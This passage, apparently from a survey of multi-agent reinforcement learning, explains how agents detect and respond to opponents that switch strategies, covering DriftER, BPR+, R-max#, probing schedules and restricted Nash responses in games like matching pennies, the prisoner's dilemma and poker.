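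Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ran their main test of DriftER in PowerTAC, a simulated electricity market in which competing brokers buy energy wholesale and sell it to customers. The agent and its opponent each wanted 20 megawatt-hours per timeslot, more than the producers could supply. At first the opponent offered at most 20 per unit, so the agent could outbid it at 25, 30 or 35. After timeslot 100 the opponent offered 34, and only the agent's bid of 35 still won. The researchers compared DriftER with MDP-CL and with TacTex, the 2013 PowerTAC champion, which could not detect a switch.

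Over ten runs of 250 timeslots, DriftER took an average of 33 timeslots to detect the switch and MDP-CL took 85. DriftER also predicted the market more accurately (68% compared with 58%) and traded about 50% more energy. Yet the two earned similar average profits, 253 for DriftER and 261 for MDP-CL, and the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. TacTex earned 219. When the opponent's bids were noisy, DriftER and MDP-CL again earned about the same, but the opponent earned 229 against DriftER and 306 against MDP-CL.

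After detecting the switch, both algorithms spent another 25 timeslots learning a new model. Of the 150 timeslots left after the switch, DriftER needed about 58 on average to detect it and get a new strategy in place, and MDP-CL needed about 110. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) report in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* that DriftER also outperformed earlier algorithms in matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

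### Recognising a strategy that returns

MDP-CL and DriftER discard their model after every alarm, so they must relearn any strategy that returns. Bayesian policy reuse (BPR) avoids this by keeping a library of known opponent strategies and a prepared response to each. For every combination of strategy and response, it also stores a performance model giving the probability of each possible payoff. The agent plays a response, observes the payoff, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which strategy it is facing.

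BPR began as a method for a single agent facing an unfamiliar task. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) adapted it to games as BPR+ in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*. Their first change was to stop any belief from falling to zero, which serves the same purpose as the reset in CUSUM. In matching pennies, suppose the library holds the 80% Heads player and the 20% Heads player. If the belief in the second can't fall below 1%, four more Tails than Heads are enough to make that player more likely than the first. This takes about six rounds after a switch, however long the first player had stayed.

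A mistaken switch does little harm here, since the agent can go back to its previous response as soon as the evidence favours it, whereas DriftER would have to relearn a model it had just discarded. But this works only if the agent can learn about the opponent from its payoffs. If the matching-pennies agent retreats to the coin toss, it wins half its rounds whatever the opponent does, so it has to look at the opponent's actions to find out when it can safely return to a best response.

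In tests on the prisoner's dilemma, BPR+ played 100-round games against an opponent that switched strategy halfway. When all the strategies were in its library, BPR+ detected a change from Tit-for-Tat to Bully within three rounds. A version of MDP-CL that was also given the possible strategies took more than 30 rounds to reach its best payoff, because it explored at random until the new behaviour matched a stored model perfectly. Averaged over six kinds of switch, with 100 games of each, BPR+ earned 2.23 per round, MDP-CL 2.00 and the WoLF learner 1.60. An agent informed of every switch in advance would have earned 2.33.

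An agent needs a separate test to detect a strategy missing from its library. BPR+ calculates how probable its recent rewards were under each known strategy, and starts to learn a new model if the average probability stays below a threshold for all of them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 over seven rounds, which suits strategies as predictable as Tit-for-Tat and Bully. It would not suit the 80% Heads player, because even the correct model gives that player's actions an average probability of only 0.68. The agent would keep trying to learn a strategy that was already in its library.

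In one experiment, BPR+ started with models of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov in its library, and the opponent played Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully for a hundred rounds each. BPR+ took about 60 rounds to detect Bully and learn a response the first time, but only about three when Bully returned, because Bully was by then in the library. In longer games with changes every 200 rounds, BPR+ averaged slightly more per round than MDP-CL (2.17 against 2.11), even though it began with an empty library.

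A library can also help an agent anticipate a switch. In *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games* (2017), Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers gave their agent an estimate of how long each opponent would stay. As the expected switch approaches, the agent moves its belief back towards the one it started with, so it is less committed when the change comes. They tested this in a small grid game in which a friendly opponent let the agent reach a prize of 10 and a hostile one blocked the way, leaving a prize of 5. The two opponents alternated every ten games. After about a hundred games, the agent chose the right prize against each. A comparison agent with a single model of both opponents mostly took the 5, even against the friendly one. However, the researchers had given the first agent the correct average interval between switches, so the experiment doesn't show what happens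 when an opponent switches earlier or later than expected.

Deep BPR+, from 2018, extends the method to larger games with neural networks. It examines the opponent's behaviour as well as the rewards, and learns new responses faster by building on old ones. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different weakness, which is that the opponent may also be using BPR and choosing each strategy in response to what it believes about the agent. The paper's algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, adds theory of mind, a second belief about what the opponent expects the agent to play. If the algorithm's win rate falls, it gives less weight to predictions based on this belief and relies more on ordinary BPR.

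Yang and colleagues compared the algorithms in a soccer game on a seven-by-seven grid. They also included DRON, a neural network that blends several learned responses and has no separate detector. The table gives each algorithm's average win rate.

| Opponent | BPR | DRON | Deep BPR+ | Bayes-ToMoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses BPR itself | 49.8% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| Switches at random among fixed strategies | 99.4% | 76.5% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
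| Alternates between these two behaviours | 66.3% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 98.5% |

The simpler methods did slightly better against opponents that switched at random, because Bayes-ToMoP needed extra time to establish that its opponent was not reasoning about it. Bayes-ToMoP's large advantage over BPR depends on being exactly one step ahead. When two copies of Bayes-ToMoP played each other, neither gained an advantage, and the same was true of two copies of BPR. Yang and colleagues also prove that Bayes-ToMoP identifies any strategy in its library with probability one. This result holds only in the long run, against an opponent that keeps the same strategy, and it sets no limit on how long identification takes.

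### Scoring actions against known types

Rewards can be rare or slow to arrive, especially when two agents work together on a task that is rewarded only at the end, but a partner's actions are visible at every step. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) used these actions to detect when a teammate changes its goal in ad hoc teamwork, where agents cooperate without having had a chance to agree on a plan. In their test, two predators had to catch the same one of six motionless prey, and the partner sometimes changed target without warning.

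Ravula and colleagues' detector calculates how likely each of the partner's recent moves would be if the partner were chasing each of the six prey. It puts the results in a grid with a row for each prey and a column for each time step, where brighter cells mean likelier moves. A partner that keeps to one target leaves a bright line along one row, and a change of target shifts the line to another row. A convolutional neural network, a type often used to classify images, is trained to recognise these shifts. It sorts each grid into one of 31 classes, one for "no change" and one for each possible switch from an old target to a new one. When the network detects a switch, the agent discards the evidence from before it and infers the new target from the rest.

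Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the record. The network classified 88% of cases correctly with 20 time steps, 72% with 16, 53% with 14 and 22% with 10. Short records were hard to classify because the partner's moves were noisy and a few steps towards one prey are often steps towards another as well. But longer records delay detection, because the network looks for a change in the middle of the record. With 20 steps, it reports the change about ten steps late.

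Ravula and colleagues then measured how long the pair took to make a catch, averaged over 150 trials. The 20-step detector made the team faster than an agent that ignored the possibility of change. The 14-step and 10-step detectors made it slower, and they also slowed the team when the partner never changed target, because each false alarm made the agent discard good evidence. A standard Bayesian detector did worst when the partner switched. It assumes a fixed distribution between changes, which did not hold here because the best move towards a prey depends on where the partner is standing. The difference between the Bayesian and neural network detectors therefore reflects that assumption as much as the advantages of a neural network.

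*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that needs no trained detector. The agent keeps a running error score for each known strategy. After every action by the opponent, the score rises by one minus the probability that the strategy gave to that action. It then falls by a fixed allowance for ordinary randomness, but never below zero. The allowance lies between the average error when the opponent follows the strategy and the average error if it chose all its actions equally often. When the score of the current model reaches a threshold, the agent switches its model to the known strategy with the lowest score and plays the response prepared for that strategy.

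A setting called strictness determines where the allowance lies between those two averages. For the 80% Heads player, Tails adds 0.8 and Heads adds 0.2, and the averages are 0.32 and 0.5. At a strictness of zero the allowance is 0.5, so Tails raises the score by 0.3 and Heads lowers it by 0.3, which is CUSUM for a switch to 20% Heads on a different scale. At a strictness of 0.9 the allowance is 0.338, and the score tends to rise when Tails makes up more than 23% of play. At 0.99 that threshold falls to 20.3%, so a player who really shows Heads 79% of the time would set off false alarms sooner or later.

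The method cannot detect a switch when the agent's model says that the opponent chooses between two actions with equal probability. Either action then produces an error of 0.5, and the allowance is also 0.5 at any strictness, so the score never changes. An agent using this model would never notice that its opponent had become predictable. Mridul and colleagues leave evenly random strategies, and strategies outside the library, to future work.

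The running-error method was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with two predators and two moving prey, where the team earned its main reward of 100 points only if it caught both. One predator changed target every hundred steps. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, the other predator averaged 90.0 points with the running-error method. An agent trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 60.1 and more often failed to catch both prey in time. The comparison is weak because the PPO agent received only the current positions, with no record of its partner's earlier moves, so any method with a memory might have beaten it. The partner also had only two strategies, and the detector was not tested on unfamiliar ones.

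### Adapting without an alarm

A network can also learn to adjust its play directly from the opponent's record, without deciding whether a switch has occurred. The designer then has no threshold to set, and a single false alarm can't make the agent discard what it has learned. DRON, which worked roughly this way, won about 75% of the time against each of the three soccer opponents. A detector with the right strategies in its library won much more often.

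*StratFormer* does the same for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. At each decision, the network receives the visible cards, the pot size, the betting, and running totals of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, it plays an equilibrium strategy and learns to predict opponents' actions. In the second, it learns to play best responses, but stays closer to equilibrium against opponents that offer little to exploit.

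Against twelve opponents absent from its training, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy on the same deals (the big blind is a standard unit for bets in poker). Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, where the gain was 0.821. StratFormer gained against eight of the twelve and lost 0.171 a hand against a player who called slightly too often, probably because it bluffed against someone who rarely folded. Against an equilibrium player, it did 0.05 worse than the equilibrium strategy.

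None of these opponents changed strategy during a match, and *StratFormer* leaves that case to future work. A late switch would probably be a problem because the running totals start from the first hand. A player who raised 60% of the time for a thousand hands and then 20% for two hundred would still appear to raise 53% of the time. The network also receives the individual actions and could give recent ones more weight, but it trained on blocks of 250 hands against a single opponent, so its training included no strategy changes.

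Language models adapt in a similar way, by reading the record of a game in their prompt, but there is much less evidence on how they handle opponents that switch strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had a model play a repeated game against an opponent that changed strategy partway through. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the model's cooperation rate fell sharply, by about 20%, and then slowly recovered. When the opponent changed to a mixture of cooperation and defection, the rate fluctuated by about 5% and gradually settled.

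*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* describes the slow recovery as a return to a balanced response, but it doesn't look like successful adaptation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that understood its opponent had switched to constant defection would cut its cooperation to near zero and keep it there. The model seems to have reacted to the switch without finding the best response, or to have found it only some of the time. We can't tell which from cooperation rates alone, because they measure what the model did, not what it expected its opponent to do.

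*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a design that could separate noticing a switch from responding to it. A language model plays matching pennies against simulated opponents that update their behaviour as they learn. The simulator records the opponent's true probability of choosing each side before every round, so the model's forecasts can be scored against it. In live games, the model's choices influence what the opponent does next. In a second test, the model forecasts from a recorded game, so every model can face the same history. If a recorded game contained an abrupt switch, the forecasts would show how many rounds the model took to notice it, and a live game would show whether it then changed its play.

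### When switches outpace detection

DriftER, BPR+ and Bayes-ToMoP all assume that no switch occurs during a learning phase. If one does, the agent learns a mixture of two strategies. In matching pennies, if a learning phase were split evenly between the 80% and 20% Heads players, the agent would see about 50% Heads and conclude that its opponent was tossing a coin and could not be exploited.

DiGiovanni and Tewari formally assume that each phase, the period between switches, lasts at least two epochs and long enough for their learning method's own guarantee to apply. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's total reward and that of an agent that knows every strategy and every switching time. Over T rounds with ℓ phases, expected regret grows at most in proportion to ℓ + √(ℓT), apart from a logarithmic factor. Per round, the main term is √(ℓ/T), which is one over the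 square root of the average phase length. If phases are a hundred times shorter, this upper bound on regret per round is ten times higher. If phase length is fixed, the bound does not shrink as the game gets longer.

The guarantee applies to slow changes. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's experiments, games lasted 100,000 rounds with only six phases, and an epoch took at least 2,500 rounds. Their agent had lower regret than both an agent that never reset its beliefs and one that reset them on a fixed schedule, with less than half the regret of either in a grid game. In a coordination game called Bach-or-Stravinsky, however, its regret grew almost in proportion to time.

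One argument for assuming that opponents switch strategies slowly enough for the agent to learn is that an advanced opponent gains little from switching faster. Such an opponent might use a strategy to teach the agent to behave in a certain way, and would switch only after the agent had refused. This is plausible when both sides can benefit from a stable arrangement, but in a zero-sum game the opponent has a strong incentive to prevent the agent from learning.

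The matching-pennies player shows how long phases must last for an agent to break even. If the player alternates between 80% and 20% Heads, and the agent uses CUSUM with the alarm at five net steps, the agent loses 0.6 a round after each switch until it detects the change, which takes 7.8 rounds on average. An agent with both strategies in its library then switches to the right response at once and earns 0.6 a round, so it breaks even when phases last about 16 rounds. An agent that first spends 25 rounds relearning through random play needs phases of about 41 rounds to break even. With phases of 100 rounds, the agent with the library earns about 0.51 a round and the one that relearns earns about 0.36.

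Below the break-even point, detecting switches can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose detection always took eight rounds and the opponent switched every eight rounds. The agent would change sides just as the opponent changed back, so it would be on the wrong side in every round and lose 0.6 each time. An agent that always played Heads would neither gain nor lose overall, because it would be right in every other phase. Real delays vary from one switch to the next, so such exact timing is unlikely unless the opponent can see when the agent has changed sides.

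## Changes that stay hidden unless the agent explores

A change detector can only work if the opponent's visible behaviour changes. Sometimes an opponent changes strategy but its visible behaviour stays the same, because the old and new strategies give the same reply to everything the agent currently does.

Suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has learned to defect against a partner who plays Bully, so both players defect every round and the agent earns 1. If the partner switches to Tit-for-Tat, it keeps defecting, because the agent's last move is always a defection. The agent therefore keeps earning 1 a round instead of the 3 that cooperation would bring. Even a perfect detector would miss the switch, because the divergence between the two behaviours is zero while the agent defects. *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues,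 2017) calls this effect shadowing. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) uses the word in a related sense in cooperative learning, for good actions that an agent undervalues because its partner failed to coordinate.

Three of the six possible switches among Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully are invisible to an agent that plays the best response. Switches between Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov are hidden because the two strategies look the same while both players cooperate, but they are harmless because cooperating is the best response to either. Only the switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat is both hidden and harmful. A switch to Bully shows up as a defection in the next round, so the agent quickly notices when a friendly partner turns hostile, but it may never notice when a hostile partner becomes willing to cooperate.

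### How caution perpetuates itself

Defecting is also the safe strategy in this game, so it is the natural fallback for an agent that has just lost points to a partner it trusted. But if the agent keeps defecting until a Tit-for-Tat partner cooperates, the partner never will, and the agent won't find out that it could safely cooperate again.

A similar pattern in human learning is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) proposed it as an alternative to explanations that attribute caution and resistance to change to people's character or culture. Learners keep choosing an option they overrate and so discover their mistake, but they avoid an option they underrate and never find out. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell)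 extends the theory to learners who try an underrated option less often without avoiding it completely.

Two cautious agents can trap each other in mutual defection. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes a program that predicts its opponent's moves and picks the action with the highest payoff over the next two turns. When it plays a copy of itself without exploring, both copies defect forever and earn 1 a round. With a temptation payoff of 5, they would average 2.25 a round if both moved entirely at random.

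The same problem arises in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among gambling machines (the "arms") with unknown payoffs. Good algorithms for machines that never change try each worse-looking machine only about log T times over T rounds. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) points out that a change detector also needs about log T observations, so collecting them without extra exploration could take most of the game.

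### What a probe costs and how often it pays

A probe is an action the agent takes to gain information, even though it looks inferior under the current model. In the example, the agent cooperates once and then goes back to defecting while it waits for the reply. Against Bully it earns 0 instead of 1, so it loses 1 point by probing. Against Tit-for-Tat it also earns 0 in the first round, but in the second round the partner copies the cooperation and the agent earns 4. The agent now knows that the partner has changed. It has to cooperate once more, earning 0, to restore mutual cooperation, and then it earns 3 a round.

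With H rounds left, this sequence earns 3H − 5 points against Tit-for-Tat, which is 2H − 5 more than the H points from constant defection. If p is the chance that the partner has already switched, the probe is worthwhile when p × (2H − 5) exceeds 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(2H − 4). This threshold is about 0.5% with a hundred rounds left and about 6% with ten.

Carmel and Markovitch (1998) made this kind of reasoning a general method in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*. Their agent keeps a probability for each of several opponent models and judges every action by its long-run contribution to expected payoff, so an action can be worth taking for what it reveals about the opponent. They had reported a year earlier, in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, that exploration significantly improved a model-based agent in the repeated prisoner's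 dilemma.

How often the agent should probe depends on how often the partner switches. Suppose a Bully phase lasts L rounds on average and the agent probes every n rounds. The agent loses about L/n points to probing before the switch. After the switch, it waits n/2 rounds on average for the next probe and loses 2 points in each, or n points in all. The combined loss, L/n + n, is smallest when n is the square root of L. For phases of a hundred rounds, the agent should probe every ten rounds, and it loses about 20 points per switch. Probing every five or every twenty rounds loses 25, so the exact interval matters little. An agent that never probes loses 2 points for every round the Tit-for-Tat phase lasts, so it does better only if that phase is shorter than about ten rounds.

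An agent seldom knows L. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) notes that the loss from probing at a constant rate grows in proportion to the rate, so the designer needs to know the number of changes to choose a good rate. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) avoids the need for this number by making the gap between probes grow with the square root of the time since the last alarm, so the gap doubles when that time quadruples. After an alarm, frequent probing resumes. This resembles the square-root rule for the prisoner's dilemma, with the time since the last alarm in place of the unknown L.

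Li and colleagues proved that their schedule achieves close to the best possible regret without being given the number of changes, provided the changes are large enough and not too close together. They also tested it with 100 phases in 20,000 rounds, where the changes are too close together for the proof to apply. Methods that were given the number of changes probed very heavily, often missed changes anyway, and did worse than the method that probed less and less. Gambling machines don't react to being tried, but an opponent who knew the schedule could wait for a long gap between probes before switching.

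### Drift exploration and R-max#

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use the term "drift exploration" for exploration that continues after the agent has learned a good strategy, to detect switches in the other agent's behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. Despite the name, they designed it for abrupt switches. In the simplest version, the agent occasionally makes a random move. This works, but many of these moves test things the agent has checked recently.

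Their algorithm R-max# chooses its probes more carefully. It builds on R-max, a learning method from 2003 that divides the game into state-action pairs, such as "both players defected last round, and now I cooperate". Until the agent has tried a pair m times, the planner assumes that it brings the highest payoff in the game, which leads the agent to try unfamiliar pairs. After m tries, the agent replaces the assumption with what it observed.

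R-max never doubts a pair once it has learned it. R-max# adds an expiry time, τ. In every round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It looks for learned pairs whose estimates are more than τ rounds old.
2. It deletes the counts for those pairs and sets their payoff back to the maximum.
3. It calculates a new plan, which now leads towards the expired pairs.
4. It plays the planned action and records the result. When a pair reaches m tries again, its new estimate goes into the model.

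In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent is defecting against Bully when its estimate of the value of cooperating expires. Cooperation now appears to be worth 4, so the agent tries it. If the partner is still Bully, the agent relearns that cooperation earns nothing and returns to defecting. If the partner has switched to Tit-for-Tat, it cooperates in return, and the agent learns the new strategy. The algorithm lets old estimates expire without checking whether the partner has switched.

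Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that after a switch, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max# reaches an expected return within 2ε of the best possible. The number of rounds it needs is at most of the order of

m|S|²|A|T³/ε³ × log²(|S||A|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is how many rounds ahead the agent plans. Halving the permitted error ε makes the bound eight times as large.

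The proof makes four assumptions. The first is that the agent knows its own states, actions and rewards. The second is that a plan based on the pairs it has learned is close to optimal. The third is that the opponent keeps each strategy for at least two full expiry periods, since a switch may come just after the agent has refreshed its estimates. The fourth is that the agent relearns every pair within a fixed time. The 2016 paper acknowledges that this last assumption is strong. It assumes much of what exploration is supposed to achieve.

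The theorem also requires τ to equal 2m|S||A|T/ε × log(|S||A|/δ). For the prisoner's dilemma, with four states, two actions, m = 2, ten rounds of planning, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, τ is about 16,000 rounds. The experiments used values between 5 and 250, so we can infer little about them from the guarantee.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma and in bargaining

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also tested four other learners in the 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma games where the WoLF learner earned about 1.63 a round. These were R-max#, MDP-CL, a version of MDP-CL that keeps exploring at random, and R-max# CL, which combines R-max# with MDP-CL's comparison of models. The table gives average payoffs per round for two switching rates.

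| Algorithm | Keeps exploring | 2% chance of a switch | 1% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every switch | – | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max# CL | Yes | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| MDP-CL with exploration | Yes | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL | No | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-max# | Yes | 1.69 | 1.73 |

Exploration raised MDP-CL's payoff by more than 0.2 a round at both rates. But R-max# alone did slightly worse than MDP-CL without exploration, because it keeps re-exploring and makes too little use of what it has learned. Exploration helped most when the agent also had a detector. Each algorithm used the settings that suited it best, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

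Probing is wasted when the best response stays the same. In 500-round games against opponents that mixed Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov at random, plain R-max earned about 2.9 a round and R-max# at most 2.75. Across all nine pairs of mixed strategies, both algorithms averaged 1.96.

In the second test, the agent negotiated to buy an item it valued at 10. One seller insisted on 8, so the best response was to offer 8 at once and gain 2. Another also started at 8 but would accept 6 after the second round of offers, so a patient buyer could gain almost 4. A buyer who always pays 8 immediately can't tell these sellers apart. When the seller switched from the first strategy to the second after 100 negotiations, R-max never detected the change and averaged 1.79. R-max# averaged 2.16 with τ set at 100, but only 1.10 with τ at 20 and 1.74 with τ at 180. The best setting matched the time of the switch, information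 an agent would not normally have, and the average over all the settings was no better than R-max's score.

R-max# did better than R-max against a seller who switched among four strategies at random times. Over 500 negotiations, it averaged 1.91 and R-max 1.67, while an agent that knew every switch averaged 2.70. R-max# made better deals, but it completed only about 71% of its negotiations, compared with 91% for R-max, because its probing lost many deals it could have had.

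### Which probes are safe

In a zero-sum game, a probe that lowers the agent's payoff raises the opponent's by the same amount, and it may not reveal anything. If the matching-pennies agent plays Tails once against the 80% Heads player, it gives up 1.2 points on average and learns nothing extra, because it sees the opponent's choice whichever side it plays. In poker, by contrast, a player who always folds to a big bet never finds out whether the opponent has started bluffing, so calling now and then is a useful probe. But *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Loftin, Saha and colleagues, shows that optimistic exploration, the principle behind R-max, can waste time on parts of a zero-sum game that don't matter strategically.

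A probe can also provoke the opponent into switching, and the resulting loss may last. Suppose the agent and its opponent are cooperating, and the agent defects once to see whether the opponent can be exploited. Against Tit-for-Tat, the agent loses 2 points in total, because it earns 4 and then 0 instead of 3 twice. But some opponents cooperate only until the first defection and then defect for good, so with a hundred rounds left, the same probe loses the agent at least 197 points.

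A cooperative probe during mutual defection carries no such risk. Whatever the reaction, the agent can return to defecting and earn at least the 1 point a round it was already earning, so it can lose only the 1 point it gives up in the probing round. In general, probing is least risky when the agent is already earning only its guaranteed payoff, and most risky when it depends on a partner's goodwill. R-max# does not make this distinction, because it treats every expired action as equally promising. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues concede that a full reset may be unsuitable where some actions are riskier than others.

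An agent can also need fewer probes if it chooses the most informative ones. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict probing to a small set of actions, chosen so that any change large enough to detect affects the results of at least one of them. In one experiment they compared trying these actions in a fixed order with favouring those that had begun to show signs of change. Over a million rounds with about 16 changes, the second method cut the average detection delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and caught 13.9 changes instead of 13.1. Over 50,000 rounds it also found changes sooner, but regret was about the same. *DARLING* (2026) extends scheduled probing to the Markov decision processes that MDP-CL and R-max# use.

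With people, the most revealing probe may be a situation rather than a single move. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) steers the interaction towards points where the person's next choice will reveal most about their goal. Sometimes the agent can ask instead. Some agents may also do better when told about an opponent than when they have to probe, since *Beyond Successful Play* found it easier to show that language models can use information they are given about an opponent than that they can work it out from the game.

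## How far to trust a model that may be wrong

An agent can limit the damage from a stale model, even without a detector, by playing a hedged response between the best response to its model and the safe strategy. It has to decide beforehand how much to risk on the model.

### The price of protection

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* compares the agent with an ideal player who knows the opponent's true strategy. The paper calls the agent's largest possible shortfall relative to that player the "missed opportunity" when its model of the opponent is right, and the "risk" when the model may be wrong in any way.

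In matching pennies, tossing a coin has a missed opportunity of 1, because it earns nothing against an opponent who always plays the same side, while the ideal player earns 1. Its risk is also 1. The best response has no missed opportunity, but its risk is 2, because a wrong model can make it lose 1 where the ideal player wins 1. Risk in this sense is larger than exploitability, since it also counts profit the agent failed to make.

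An agent can reduce its missed opportunity only by increasing its risk, and the reverse. Suppose its missed opportunity is at most 1 − λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. If the model correctly predicts an opponent who always plays Tails, the ideal player earns 1. An agent that plays Heads with probability h earns 1 − 2h, which is 2h less, so h can be at most (1 − λ)/2. Suppose instead that the model predicts constant Tails but the opponent always plays Heads. The agent sees only the model, so it uses the same h and earns 2h − 1. This is 2 − 2h less than the ideal player's 1, a shortfall of at least 1 + λ. The missed opportunity and the risk therefore always add up to at least 2.

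An agent reaches this limit by playing the best response with probability λ and tossing a coin otherwise. So in matching pennies, no strategy does better than a simple mixture of the two, and λ measures how far the agent trusts its model.

The general theorem covers games in which two players each choose once from a table of payoffs. Let μ be the largest average payoff, in absolute value, that can occur against any opponent the agent considers possible. Let ν be what a best response earns against the toughest of those opponents, and let η be the largest distance between any two of them, which is at most 2. A mixture with weight λ can keep the missed opportunity to at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) and the risk to at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη. There are also games in which any strategy with a missed opportunity this small has a risk of at least (κμ − ν)(1 + λ), where κ is another measure of how much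 the possible opponents differ. The two bounds on risk both equal (1 + λ)μ when the game is fair (ν = 0) and the agent rules out no strategy (η = 2 and κ = 1).

The upper bound can fail when the agent considers only a few opponents. If it considers only two, who play Heads 80% and 20% of the time, μ is 0.6 and η is 1.2, so the formula limits the risk of the best response to 0.72. But an agent that mistakes one player for the other loses 0.6 when it could have won 0.6, a gap of 1.2.

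For games that move through a series of states, the upper and lower bounds differ by constant factors that can be large. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before and the game's value is zero, the upper bound on missed opportunity is about 400 times the lower bound. The analysis also assumes that the game's dynamics stay the same and leaves beliefs that vary over time to future work. The matching-pennies result applies to any single round after a switch, because the risk covers every possible opponent, but it doesn't limit how many such rounds there will be.

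### Hedging against the 80% Heads player

An agent that trusts its model with weight λ plays Heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. It earns 0.6λ a round against the player who plays Heads 80% of the time, and loses 0.6λ a round after that player switches to 20%. The table shows the loss if the agent takes 7.8 rounds to notice the switch, which is the average delay of the CUSUM detector with its alarm at five steps.

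| Trust in the model (λ) | Chance of Heads | Gain per round before the switch | Loss over 7.8 rounds after it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.45 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 4.7 | 1 |

Hedging multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change the break-even point. At any λ above zero, the agent needs about 7.8 rounds of successful exploitation to make up for each missed switch. If the player usually goes longer than that between switches, an agent that cares only about its average total should play the full best response. Otherwise it should toss a coin. An intermediate λ makes sense for an agent that can't risk a large loss, or that has no idea how often the player switches.

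### Getting more for the same risk

In games with more than two actions, a plain mixture usually earns less than the agent could get at the same exploitability. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing Paper earns 0.25 a round but has an exploitability of 1, because a player who always chose Scissors would win every round. If the agent plays Paper a third of the time and a random move otherwise, it earns 0.083 and its exploitability is one third. If it instead plays Paper two-thirds of the time and Rock one-third, it earns 0.167 at the same exploitability. This strategy earns more because it leaves out Scissors, which loses to the player's frequent Rock, while playing Rock some of the time protects the agent if the opponent switches to Scissors.

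McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case payoff is at most ε below the guaranteed payoff of the safe strategy. Their agent picks the ε-safe strategy that earns most against its model, but finding this strategy directly is practical only in small games.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes a way to set how far a poker agent trusts its model of an opponent. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy. The agent can't see which of the two applies. Its equilibrium strategy in this game, called a restricted Nash response, is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1.

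Against the 80% Heads player, the restricted Nash response switches from the coin toss to always Heads when p rises above 0.625. The free opponent would punish constant Heads by always playing Tails, so constant Heads earns 0.6p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only above that value. In a larger game, different parts of the strategy change at different values of p, so the agent has many compromises to choose from.

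Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. The free opponent already plays whatever is worst for the agent, so a strategy that was no more exploitable but earned more against the model would do better whenever the opponent had to follow the model and no worse otherwise. It would then earn more than the restricted Nash response in the modified game, which is impossible because an equilibrium strategy is a best response there.

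They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. For each of seven poker programs, they computed an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing p to keep the restricted Nash response's exploitability near 100. They then played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

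The best responses won between 33 and 2,170 from the programs they targeted, but their averages over all eight opponents ranged from −148 to 3. The restricted Nash responses won between 31 and 582 from their targets and averaged between 43 and 78 overall. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so the restricted responses were clearly better only when the model fitted the opponent, though they usually still won or lost little when it didn't.

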